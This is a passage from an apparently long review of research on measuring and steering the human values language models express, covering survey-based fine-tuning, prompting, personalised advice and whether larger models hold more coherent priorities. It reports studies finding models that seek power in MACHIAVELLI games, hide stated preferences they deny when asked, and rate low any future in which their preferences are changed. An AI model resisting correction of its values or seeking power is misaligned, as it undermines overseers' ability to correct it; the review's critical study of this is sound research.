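| Universalism | Less active | 3.62 → −0.22 | 8.17 → 2.16 | 14.55 → −11.76 |

Every change went in the predicted direction, so the wording matters. One plausible reason is that the Reddit posts describe what people did, and active statements resemble them more closely. The rewriting may also have changed the statements' content. In Schwartz's theory, conformity is largely about restraint, which statements about organising or contributing capture less well. Even after the rewriting, the gains for conformity were small, equivalent to one or two percentage points of probability.

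A developer who had only the survey would have called the original conformity training a success. Qwen3's conformity ratings fell further than its security ratings, but its judgments shifted most on security and moved the wrong way on conformity. Judgments may also improve without a drop in survey ratings. Falcon3's ratings of new hedonism statements did not fall, but its judgments on posts about hedonism showed a gain of 8.13%, based on only 20 posts.

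A better score on the survey used for training is therefore not proof of alignment, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

The claims for the method have also become more cautious. *Survey-to-Behavior* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025), the first version of this work, reported "substantial shifts" in behaviour. The revision stresses that transfer depends on the model, the value and the wording, and warns against relying on survey training alone to make a model safe.

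### Raising values and playing games

Most developers would rather strengthen benevolence than weaken it. Nie and colleagues tested strengthening values by setting the target value's ratings to 6. Across all ten values, judgments moved in the intended direction by 0.61% in Falcon3, 3.61% in Llama 3.1 and 2.11% in Qwen3. When they lowered the values instead, the shifts were 5.02%, 10.54% and 18.33%. Raising benevolence moved judgments by 1.40%, 5.31% and 0.73%.

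The models already rated most values highly, which left little room for higher ratings. This seriously limits the use of surveys as training targets. If a model already gives a benevolence statement the top rating, training on the survey cannot raise that rating, even if the model's behaviour could still improve a lot.

The researchers also had the models play MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that record power-seeking and ethical violations as well as points. The table shows changes relative to the control version.

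| Training | Measure | Falcon3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower achievement | Game score | −9.55 | −3.08 | −7.30 |
| Lower achievement | Ethical violations | −1.43 | −0.54 | −4.95 |
| Lower power | Game score | −5.20 | −2.21 | 6.64 |
| Lower power | Power-seeking | −1.69 | 5.45 | 0.00 |
| Lower power | Ethical violations | −3.25 | 3.26 | −2.12 |

Lowering achievement had the expected effect, since players are instructed to complete as many achievements as possible. Lowering power did not work reliably, and it led Llama 3.1 to seek more power and commit more violations. Nie and colleagues point out that their power statements mostly describe legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, while the games record harmful ways of gaining power. Lowering an agent's power ratings to make it less power-hungry could therefore have the opposite effect.

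The games come closest to testing behaviour, because each choice affects what happens next. But the models choose an action by typing its number, and they had just been trained to answer many prompts with a 1. A habit of typing 1 could change how a model plays without changing its priorities. This habit can't be the whole explanation, since training on power involved it too and had no consistent effect on the score. Shuffling the action numbers would show how much the habit matters.

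### Rewarding responses instead of ratings

A model trained on ordinary responses doesn't have to generalize from questionnaires to conversation. Yao and colleagues took this approach in 2024 with *Value FULCRA*, a dataset of about 20,000 model responses with value labels. GPT-4 labelled each response under five sets of instructions, and the researchers kept the majority label. Three annotators corrected the labels for the responses on which the five labels differed most. On a sample of the more consistent labels, all three annotators agreed with GPT-4 more than 85% of the time.

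Yao and colleagues then trained an evaluator that predicted the labels with 87% accuracy. They used it to reward Alpaca 7B, an early chatbot, for responses close to a target profile. This table shows the average distance from five targets before and after training.

| Target | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.001 | 0.512 | 49% |
| Benevolence | 0.832 | 0.794 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 3.298 | 2.243 | 32% |
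| France | 3.384 | 2.519 | 26% |
| Netherlands | 3.169 | 2.408 | 24% |

The model moved towards every target, but barely towards benevolence. The country results are hard to interpret without knowing how far the model trained for France ended up from the Dutch target, because if the three countries' profiles are similar, a model that simply became safer might move closer to all of them. However, Yao and colleagues report that the trained models reproduced one difference between the countries, as security gained much less under the Dutch target than under the French one.

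The same evaluator supplied the reward and scored these changes. Yao and colleagues noticed that GPT models scored lower than Llama 2 on security and benevolence, mainly because the GPT models tended to refuse dangerous requests outright, while Llama 2 added warnings and suggested legal alternatives. Training on such scores could teach a model to write more warnings without making it less likely to help with dangerous requests.

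People and GPT-4 compared the quality of the responses. In the main experiment, which used a target chosen for safety, the value-based reward produced better responses than standard RLHF with the same amount of data and did about as well as RLHF with five times as much. This suggests that value labels are an efficient way to make a model less harmful, although the training still made it somewhat less helpful.

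### Side effects on other values

Changing one value can change others. Nie and colleagues trained their models to keep the other nine values at baseline, but when they lowered Llama 3.1's rating of security, its ratings of the other values still moved by an average of 0.89 points. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) propose ways to measure such side effects. They use 29,568 combinations of a situation, a value and an action that supports or violates the value. A model rates the actions before and after an intervention, and they convert the ratings into value scores from −1 to 1.

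The simplest measure divides the change in another value by the change in the target:

side effect = average change in the other value ÷ size of the change in the target value

If a developer raises a model's security score by 0.20 and its self-direction score falls by 0.10, the side effect is −0.5, meaning that self-direction falls by half a point for every point security rises. A test of security alone would not show this drop.

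Chen and Shen's main measure, the "tax", measures whether values change together. For each situation, they calculate how much each value's score changed. They then correlate these changes for every pair of values and combine the correlations into one number. Conformity, tradition and security, which are close together on Schwartz's circle, were often the values whose changes correlated most strongly with changes in other values.

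The tax is hard to use as a warning sign. It treats any joint movement of values as undesirable, even though Schwartz's theory predicts that neighbouring values should move together. It also varied little when the researchers steered four models with examples in the prompt, staying between 0.09 and 0.15 while the gain on the target ranged from −0.18 to 0.83. By their formula, excluding each value's correlation with itself, a tax in that range corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.03 to 0.05 between the changes in two values.

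Chen and Shen fine-tuned only one model, Qwen3 4B. They say ordinary fine-tuning achieved a higher gain than DPO, but their results for lowering the power value suggest otherwise. Gains at six points during training ranged from −0.081 to 0.029 with ordinary fine-tuning and from −0.005 to 0.125 with DPO. Because ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the target value, comparing the two methods' side effects is not very informative here.

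The study measured success only by the model's own ratings of described actions. People checked a sample of the situations and actions but not the effects of the training. The side effects are therefore changes in the model's ratings and may not appear in its behavior.

### Prompts as an alternative to training

Developers may not need to train a model to change the values it expresses if an instruction in the prompt can do so. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested how much prompts can change these values. It gave 500 prompts to ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4, and told them to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a particular value.

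Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 and GLM-4 shifted most. They even expressed much less benevolence when told to reject it. Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 shifted least, especially when told to reject a value. Hedonism was easy to raise but hard to lower. Security mostly fell, because the models already expressed a lot of it.

Conformity hardly moved in either direction. It was also the value that failed to transfer in Nie and colleagues' experiment, which used a different method and different models. Conformity may be difficult to detect in a written answer because it consists largely of things a person refrains from doing.

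When Kim and colleagues set five values at once, the one with the strongest positive instruction dominated. Instructions to reject the others mostly weakened them without reversing them. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to express a whole profile, because a profile specifies the balance among all ten values.

Another model, Gemma 3, judged the responses by ranking each one against texts whose strength on a value the researchers had already estimated. In a separate comparison, different models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value in 48% of cases when they scored texts directly, but in 29% when they ranked them. To check the method, 25 people chose between pairs of texts, and their choices matched its rankings 85.3% of the time. But Gemma 3 was also one of the ten models in the experiment, and one of the easiest to steer, so it would be worth repeating the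 test with a different judge.

Kim and colleagues used 5% of the data from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion surveys, to build value profiles of 22 demographic groups. They then asked three models to predict each group's most common answers and compared the predictions with people's real answers.

| Model | Correct with the group's name only | Correct with its value profile |
|---|---|---|
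| Qwen3 32B | 56.6% | 59.1% |
| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 55.7% |
| GLM-4 32B | 56.8% | 59.1% |

The profiles helped all three models, though not for every kind of group. Phi-4 improved from 44.5% to 57.4% on religious groups but fell from 60.3% to 57.2% on regional groups. The profiles drew on the groups' survey answers and the baseline prompts did not, so the improvement may come from the extra information rather than from describing it as values. A fairer comparison would give the models a few of those answers directly.

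Zhang and colleagues tried to predict when prompts would be enough. For each of Schwartz's ten values in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, they recommended the least resource-intensive method that moved the value past a threshold: a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning or a new round of pre-training. They then tested the 20 recommendations on a second dataset, and 14 of them held up.

A developer who always recommended a prompt would have beaten that 70% success rate, because a prompt was the least resource-intensive effective method in 17 of the 20 cases. The test also provides no new evidence about fine-tuning, because its DPO figures are identical to those in the original results.

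Prompts alone could shift most of these values. In one demonstration, a prompt raised Qwen2.5's power score from 0.44 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the researchers' results had classed power as a value to change through fine-tuning. But the value profiles come from the models' own answers to survey questions, so these shifts are changes in stated values. No human evaluation or behavioural test confirmed that the models had changed in any other way.

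### Fitting a model to one person

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, use the questionnaire to choose which values a model should express, but train the model on written advice. They gave a 57-item PVQ to 959 Americans and picked 152 of the resulting profiles that were as different from one another as possible.

They also created 1,501 situations in which two values conflict. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, 25% of those asking for personal advice contained such a conflict.

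For each request, a language model rates the relevance of each of the 19 values as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each rating by the user's centred score for that value and picks the two values with the highest results. In an invented example, a user asks whether to leave a family business.

| Value | User's centred score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction in action | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
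| Personal security | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Tradition | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Stimulation | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant would emphasise self-direction and security in its advice and play down tradition. Stimulation is this user's highest value, but it has no effect because it is not relevant to the request.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared several ways of getting the model to express the chosen values. A prompt that named the values worked better than a description of the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity. It also worked better than a prompt with the user's entire profile, which suggests that models have trouble identifying which parts of a long profile matter. Combining the prompt with DPO on pairs of responses, one that expressed a value and one that didn't, worked best. This training uses the same kind of text the assistant will write, so it does not depend on transfer from questionnaire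 answers. Power, achievement and the other self-enhancement values were the hardest to steer.

A response counts as successful if the values it expresses match the user's profile. The researchers did not aim to predict users' choices or to maximise agreement with their decisions. A close match therefore doesn't show that the advice is good for the user, or that the user would prefer it to an answer that weighed both sides.

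The benefits may also be smaller for most people than for those in the 152 profiles. The profiles are unusually varied, so they include many people whose priorities differ sharply from a model's usual advice. Errors in the questionnaire matter too, because moving one answer by one label can change which two values the assistant emphasises.

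## Whether larger models understand values better

When a value profile guides an AI system, a language model usually judges which values a request or reply involves. If larger models understand values better, these judgments should improve as models grow, even without special training. Whether larger models do understand values better depends on what "understand" means. Researchers have tested at least four abilities under that name, and size does not affect them all in the same way.

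| Ability | What the model has to do | What happens in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a value | Say whether a text expresses it | Modest and uneven improvement |
| Explaining a value | Give reasons why a text expresses it | Slight improvement in the one family tested at several sizes |
| Predicting a person's values | Work out someone's answers from their other answers | Clear improvement within two families |
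| Holding values | Make choices that fit one set of priorities | More coherent in models up to early 2025, disputed for newer ones |

These abilities can come apart. A con artist may be very good at recognising, explaining and predicting other people's kindness without being kind.

### A claim that understanding declines

In *ValueDCG*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) claim that larger models understand values less well. (This is not the team that compared 106 models with people around the world.) *ValueDCG* argues that understanding a value requires both recognising it in a text ("know what") and explaining why it is there ("know why").

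The two versions of the paper report conflicting results. The September 2023 version tested five models and found that recognition improved with size, while explanations were good at every size. The June 2024 version reports that explanation improves faster than recognition and concludes that understanding declines as models grow.

The 2023 version is weak evidence about whether larger models understand values better. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and also judged the models, so a high score may only show that a model agrees with GPT-4. The five models came from different families, so differences in training could explain the differences in their scores. The test also left out universalism.

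The 2024 version fixed much of this. It compared three sizes of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and added the newer Llama 3 8B. It used human-labelled texts covering all ten Schwartz values and three moral concepts: justice, duty and common sense.

For the recognition score, a model classifies short texts by whether they express a given value. For the Schwartz values, the possible labels are "yes", "no" and "not applicable". The score is the percentage of the model's labels that match the human labels, on up to 500 texts per value.

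For the explanation score, the model receives the text together with the correct label. It writes three short passages, which explain why the text reflects the value, describe a change that would make it express the opposite, and answer a possible objection. GPT-4o grades each passage from 1 to 5, and the researchers convert the average to the same scale as the recognition score. They then calculate

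gap for a value = |recognition score − explanation score|

and average the gaps over the 13 values and concepts. A larger gap is supposed to mean worse understanding. The last column here is a simpler comparison, the average explanation score minus the average recognition score.

| Llama 2 model | Recognition | Explanation | Gap | Difference between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 45.3 | 67.2 | 23.4 | 21.9 |
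| 13B | 45.0 | 69.8 | 24.9 | 24.8 |
| 70B | 51.5 | 71.8 | 26.0 | 20.3 |

The averages contradict the conclusion. Recognition rose by 6.2 points from the smallest model to the largest, while explanation rose by only 4.6. Explanation improved more than recognition only between the 7B and 13B models, where recognition hardly changed.

The gap is the size of the difference between a model's recognition and explanation scores, regardless of which is higher. On conformity, recognition rose from 77.0 in the 7B model to 94.4 in the 70B model, and explanation rose from 67.7 to 80.0. The gap widened from 9.3 to 14.4, so by this measure the larger model understands conformity less well, even though it did much better on both scores.

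The whole increase in the average gap also comes from one value, security. Its recognition score fell from 45.2 in the 7B model to 14.3 in the 70B model, while its explanation score rose slightly. Without security, the average gaps for the three sizes are about 23.5, 24.7 and 23.5. The largest model had a smaller gap than the smallest one for seven of the 13 values and concepts.

### Why the gap does not measure understanding

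Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a small gap can mean a model is weak at both recognition and explanation. A model that scored 20 on both tests would have a gap of zero, while one that scored 95 on recognition and 75 on explanation would have a gap of 20. In their results, Llama 3 8B has the smallest average gap, 19.5, and also the lowest average explanation score, 66.9.

They also warn against comparing the recognition and explanation scores within one model, because the two have different distributions. The gap is such a comparison. The explanation score depends on how generous the grader is, and no natural level of generosity makes 70 points for an explanation equal to 70% of labels correct. If a more generous grader had added 15 points to every explanation, the three gaps would be about 37, 40 and 35, and the largest model would appear to understand values best.

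The researchers instructed GPT-4o, the grader, to be "strict and mean" and to give 1 or 2 points as often as possible, because it had been more generous than the human graders. The instructions also contain an apparent mistake, since the examples for the first passage use the same answer about a stolen strawberry to illustrate both 1 point and 5 points. As a check, ten people graded 200 sets of explanations, and GPT-4o's grades broadly agreed with theirs. However, the researchers had adjusted the instructions to match those grades, so the agreement is not an independent test.

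Some of the recognition scores are worse than guessing. Guessing among three options would be right about 33% of the time, but Llama 2 70B scored 32.4% on power, 23.2% on self-direction and 14.3% on security. With several hundred texts, bad luck can't explain a score as low as 14.3%. The model must have consistently given answers that the human labellers rejected, either because it was biased towards one option or because it interpreted the question differently. On the three moral concepts, which have only two labels, all three Llama 2 models averaged between 40% and 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

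Some of the mismatches may come from wrong labels. The Schwartz texts come from ValueNet. When Han and colleagues checked a sample of its items against people's value scores, only 5% kept their original label. That check can reject correct labels, but it gives a reason to doubt that every mismatch is the model's mistake. It also makes it hard to accept the researchers' explanation that safety training has left models with a poor grasp of "potentially risky" values. They list security among the values that models understand worst, along with power and self-direction, but security does not seem risky.

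Zhang and colleagues' warning that a model may write a convincing explanation without having recognised the value is better supported. Their explanation test makes this easy because it gives the model the correct label. Researchers could test for this directly by giving the model a wrong label and checking whether it argues for that label just as well. If it did, good explanations would be evidence of fluent writing rather than understanding.

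### Recognising values in political texts

A newer study, *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), tested recognition on harder material. It used 14,569 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, which people had labelled with the 19 refined Schwartz values. These sentences rarely name a value. A sentence about migration, for instance, may appeal to the security of society without using the word "security". About half the sentences have no label.

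The researchers scored each model by F1, which here measures how well the sentences a model labels with a value match those that people labelled with that value. They averaged the scores over the 19 values, so a rare value such as humility counts as much as a common one.

Researchers compared three general language models, which received only definitions of the values, with two much smaller DeBERTa models trained on thousands of labelled sentences from the same collection.

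| Model | Parameters | Sentence alone | Sentence with its full document | Sentence with two retrieved notes on values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.198 | 0.181 | 0.219 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.215 | 0.171 | 0.241 |
| Mistral Large | 123 billion | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.236 |
| DeBERTa base (trained) | 0.18 billion | 0.260 | 0.285 | 0.273 |
| DeBERTa large (trained) | 0.44 billion | 0.242 | 0.280 | 0.258 |

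Mistral Large beat Gemma 3 in these three conditions and three others, but only by 0.010 to 0.024. Qwen2.5 sometimes scored below Gemma 3, despite having six times as many parameters. The notes in the last column are short passages about particular values, such as how to tell personal security from the security of society. Adding the two most relevant notes raised the general models' scores by 0.021 to 0.028 when they were given the sentence alone, about as much as the largest gain from a tenfold increase in size.

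Yeste and Rosso caution that they tested only one model of each size, each from a different family, so they can't separate the effect of size from other differences. Gemma 3, for example, is both the smallest and the newest of the three, so the comparison may understate how much size alone would help.

The small trained models scored much higher, but this does not mean that they understand values more deeply. Their training data had the same kinds of texts and labelling conventions as the test data. Where people disagree about a sentence, a model trained on these labels has an advantage because it can learn which reading the labellers tended to choose. A few labelled examples in the prompt might help the general models, and larger models might benefit more from them, but Yeste and Rosso did not test this.

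All of these scores are well below the 88.7% that models achieved when they picked the action reflecting a given value from four options. In that test, a model had written every option to express a particular value, and one option was always right. A politician's sentence, by contrast, may express several values faintly or none at all. Because a high score on clear examples may not carry over, a developer who plans to use a model as a rater should test it on texts like those it will rate.

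### Predicting a person's answers

A model that has inferred what matters to someone should be able to predict that person's answers to new questions. Jiang and colleagues tested this with the same World Values Survey answers they used to measure how much individuals differ. They turned the answers into plain statements, such as "I feel very secure these days". For each of 800 people, they gave a model 200 of the person's statements and had it predict the person's position on 39 other questions. The researchers repeated this with three different sets of questions.

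Random guessing was right 45.4% of the time when answers were sorted into broad positions. GPT-4o scored 54.8% with no information about the person and 63.5% with the 200 statements. The study includes small and large models from the same families, so it is better evidence about the effect of model size than the comparison of political texts.

| Smaller model | Correct | Larger model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
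| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.2% | Llama 3.1 70B | 63.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 55.9% | Mixtral 8x22B | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8% | GPT-4o | 63.5% |

The gain from using a larger model depends on the subject. On religious values, the larger Llama model scored 72.8% and the smaller one 57.5%. On happiness and well-being, they scored 79.5% and 77.5%. GPT-4o's results suggest that larger models are better at using evidence about a person, which helps only where that evidence is informative. Its accuracy on religion rose from 37.2% to 72.8% when it read the person's statements, but its accuracy on happiness did not improve, because most people give similar answers and the statements added little.

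The larger Llama model's accuracy also varied less between groups of people. Jiang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across groups, such as people with low, middle and high incomes, and averaged it over 13 characteristics. It was 2.97 percentage points for the 8B model and 1.94 for the 70B model. But size does not guarantee more even accuracy, since an earlier version of GPT-4o had the same overall accuracy as Llama 3.1 70B but a standard deviation of 2.87.

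The best untrained model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right only 64.7% of the time, no better than always choosing the world's most common answer, which requires no understanding of the individual. When the answers were divided more finely, GPT-4o was right 35.6% of the time, compared with 48.7% for this simple rule. GPT-4o was given 200 statements about the person, but these did not make up for lacking a table of how common each answer is.

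Training helped far more than size. When Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on other people's survey answers, its accuracy reached 74.7% on the broad positions and 60.6% on the finer ones. On the broad positions, it scored 11 points above the 70B model without this training, but only about one point above a method that finds the survey respondents who most resemble the person and takes their most common answer. The trained model used answers from far fewer people than that method, so it was more data-efficient, but its accuracy may come largely from correlations between answers.

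All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may predict people's answers better. A fair test of newer models would still need to include the most common answer as a baseline. A score of 65% is not evidence that a model partly understands a person when always guessing the most common answer scores equally well.

### Whether larger models have more coherent priorities

The fourth ability concerns the model's own choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, could describe the choices of 23 models. The models chose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and saw each pair in both orders.

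They treated each outcome's utility as a normal distribution with a mean and a variance, which allows for some inconsistency:

chance of choosing A over B = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) ÷ √(variance of A + variance of B))

Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given number. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and each variance is 0.5, the model is predicted to choose A about 84% of the time. The better these predictions match choices not used to fit the means and variances, the more coherent the preferences are.

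The predictions improved as models became more capable. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, also became rarer. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all trios, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. More capable models ranked the outcomes more similarly to one another. The largest models also named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time when they answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire.

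Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow. Many of their charts plot coherence against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. The finding is therefore about general ability, which depends on training data and methods as well as size.

Larger models may look more decisive and coherent partly because they read the questions better, rather than because they hold firmer values. A weak model that always picks the first option will look indifferent between A and B when each pair is shown in both orders. A stronger model that responds to the content will look more decisive and coherent, even if its preferences are shallow. The same problem affects the finding in *Value Portrait* that larger models separated their value scores more widely.

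Later studies give mixed results. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports the same link between capability and coherence in models' choices among real-world tasks. But in Zhou and Ackerman's experiments on sponsored writing, fitted rankings predicted 93.6% of the choices of a model with only 9 billion parameters, compared with an average of 94.4% for all seven models. By that test, a small model from 2026 is already about as coherent as much larger ones, so increasing size can improve coherence only slightly.

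A harder test changes the outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, a model that prefers a treaty limiting fishing in endangered waters to a new public holiday should still prefer the treaty if it bans fishing there altogether. The researchers compared 100 of these seven-version sets with 30 fixed statements and counted how often the model's preference for an outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

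| Model | Never fell, reasoning off | Never fell, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle model was the most coherent, and letting a model reason first mattered more than its size. GLM-4.5, however, scored lower with reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0%, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they nearly always chose the higher one as the better version.

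Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output, may make the small model more coherent. They also point out that distillation makes the effect of size hard to isolate, because some of a distilled model's behaviour comes from its larger teacher.

Their measure also has a weakness. A model that always rejects the treaty, however good the treaty becomes, passes the test because its preference never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its choices changed little from one step of the ladder to the next. With reasoning on, only 58.0% of its comparisons showed a statistically clear upward trend, compared with 86.1% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning. Nano responded more to the improvements, but unevenly, and Opus was steadier partly because it responded less. It isn't clear which pattern shows a better understanding of values.

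The way a question is asked can also change the ranking. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments that should all have followed from a single set of dollar values. No model's judgments did, and the inconsistencies were sometimes large enough to reverse which of two offers a model preferred. A utility function can therefore predict a model's answers to one kind of question very well and fail on another kind.

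### Coherent priorities can be bad ones

A model's priorities can be coherent without being acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues estimated from GPT-4o's choices that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny this preference when asked directly. If the estimate is right, GPT-4o can describe fairness well and still make choices that most people would call unfair.

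The ratio of ten to one is less certain than it sounds. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

utility of saving N lives = a × ln(N) + b

where a is how strongly the model responds to the number of lives and b is its starting preference for the country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. With a difference of 1.15, the rate is about 3 when a is 1, but 10 when a is 0.5. A model that pays little attention to numbers will therefore appear to have extreme priorities even if its preference between the countries is mild. Asking it to choose between one life in each country would show the preference without this exaggeration.

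Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more opposed to having their preferences changed. The models gave low ratings to imagined futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. These are stated choices, and the researchers do not claim that current models resist retraining. But the result is a reason not to treat coherence as good in itself, because a model with firm priorities is safer only if those priorities are right.

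A developer who replaces a small model with a larger one from the same family can reasonably expect better predictions of what users will say, and perhaps better labels. The developer would need to test the larger model's own priorities separately, because none of the evidence on recognition, explanation or prediction shows that a model adopts the values it can identify.
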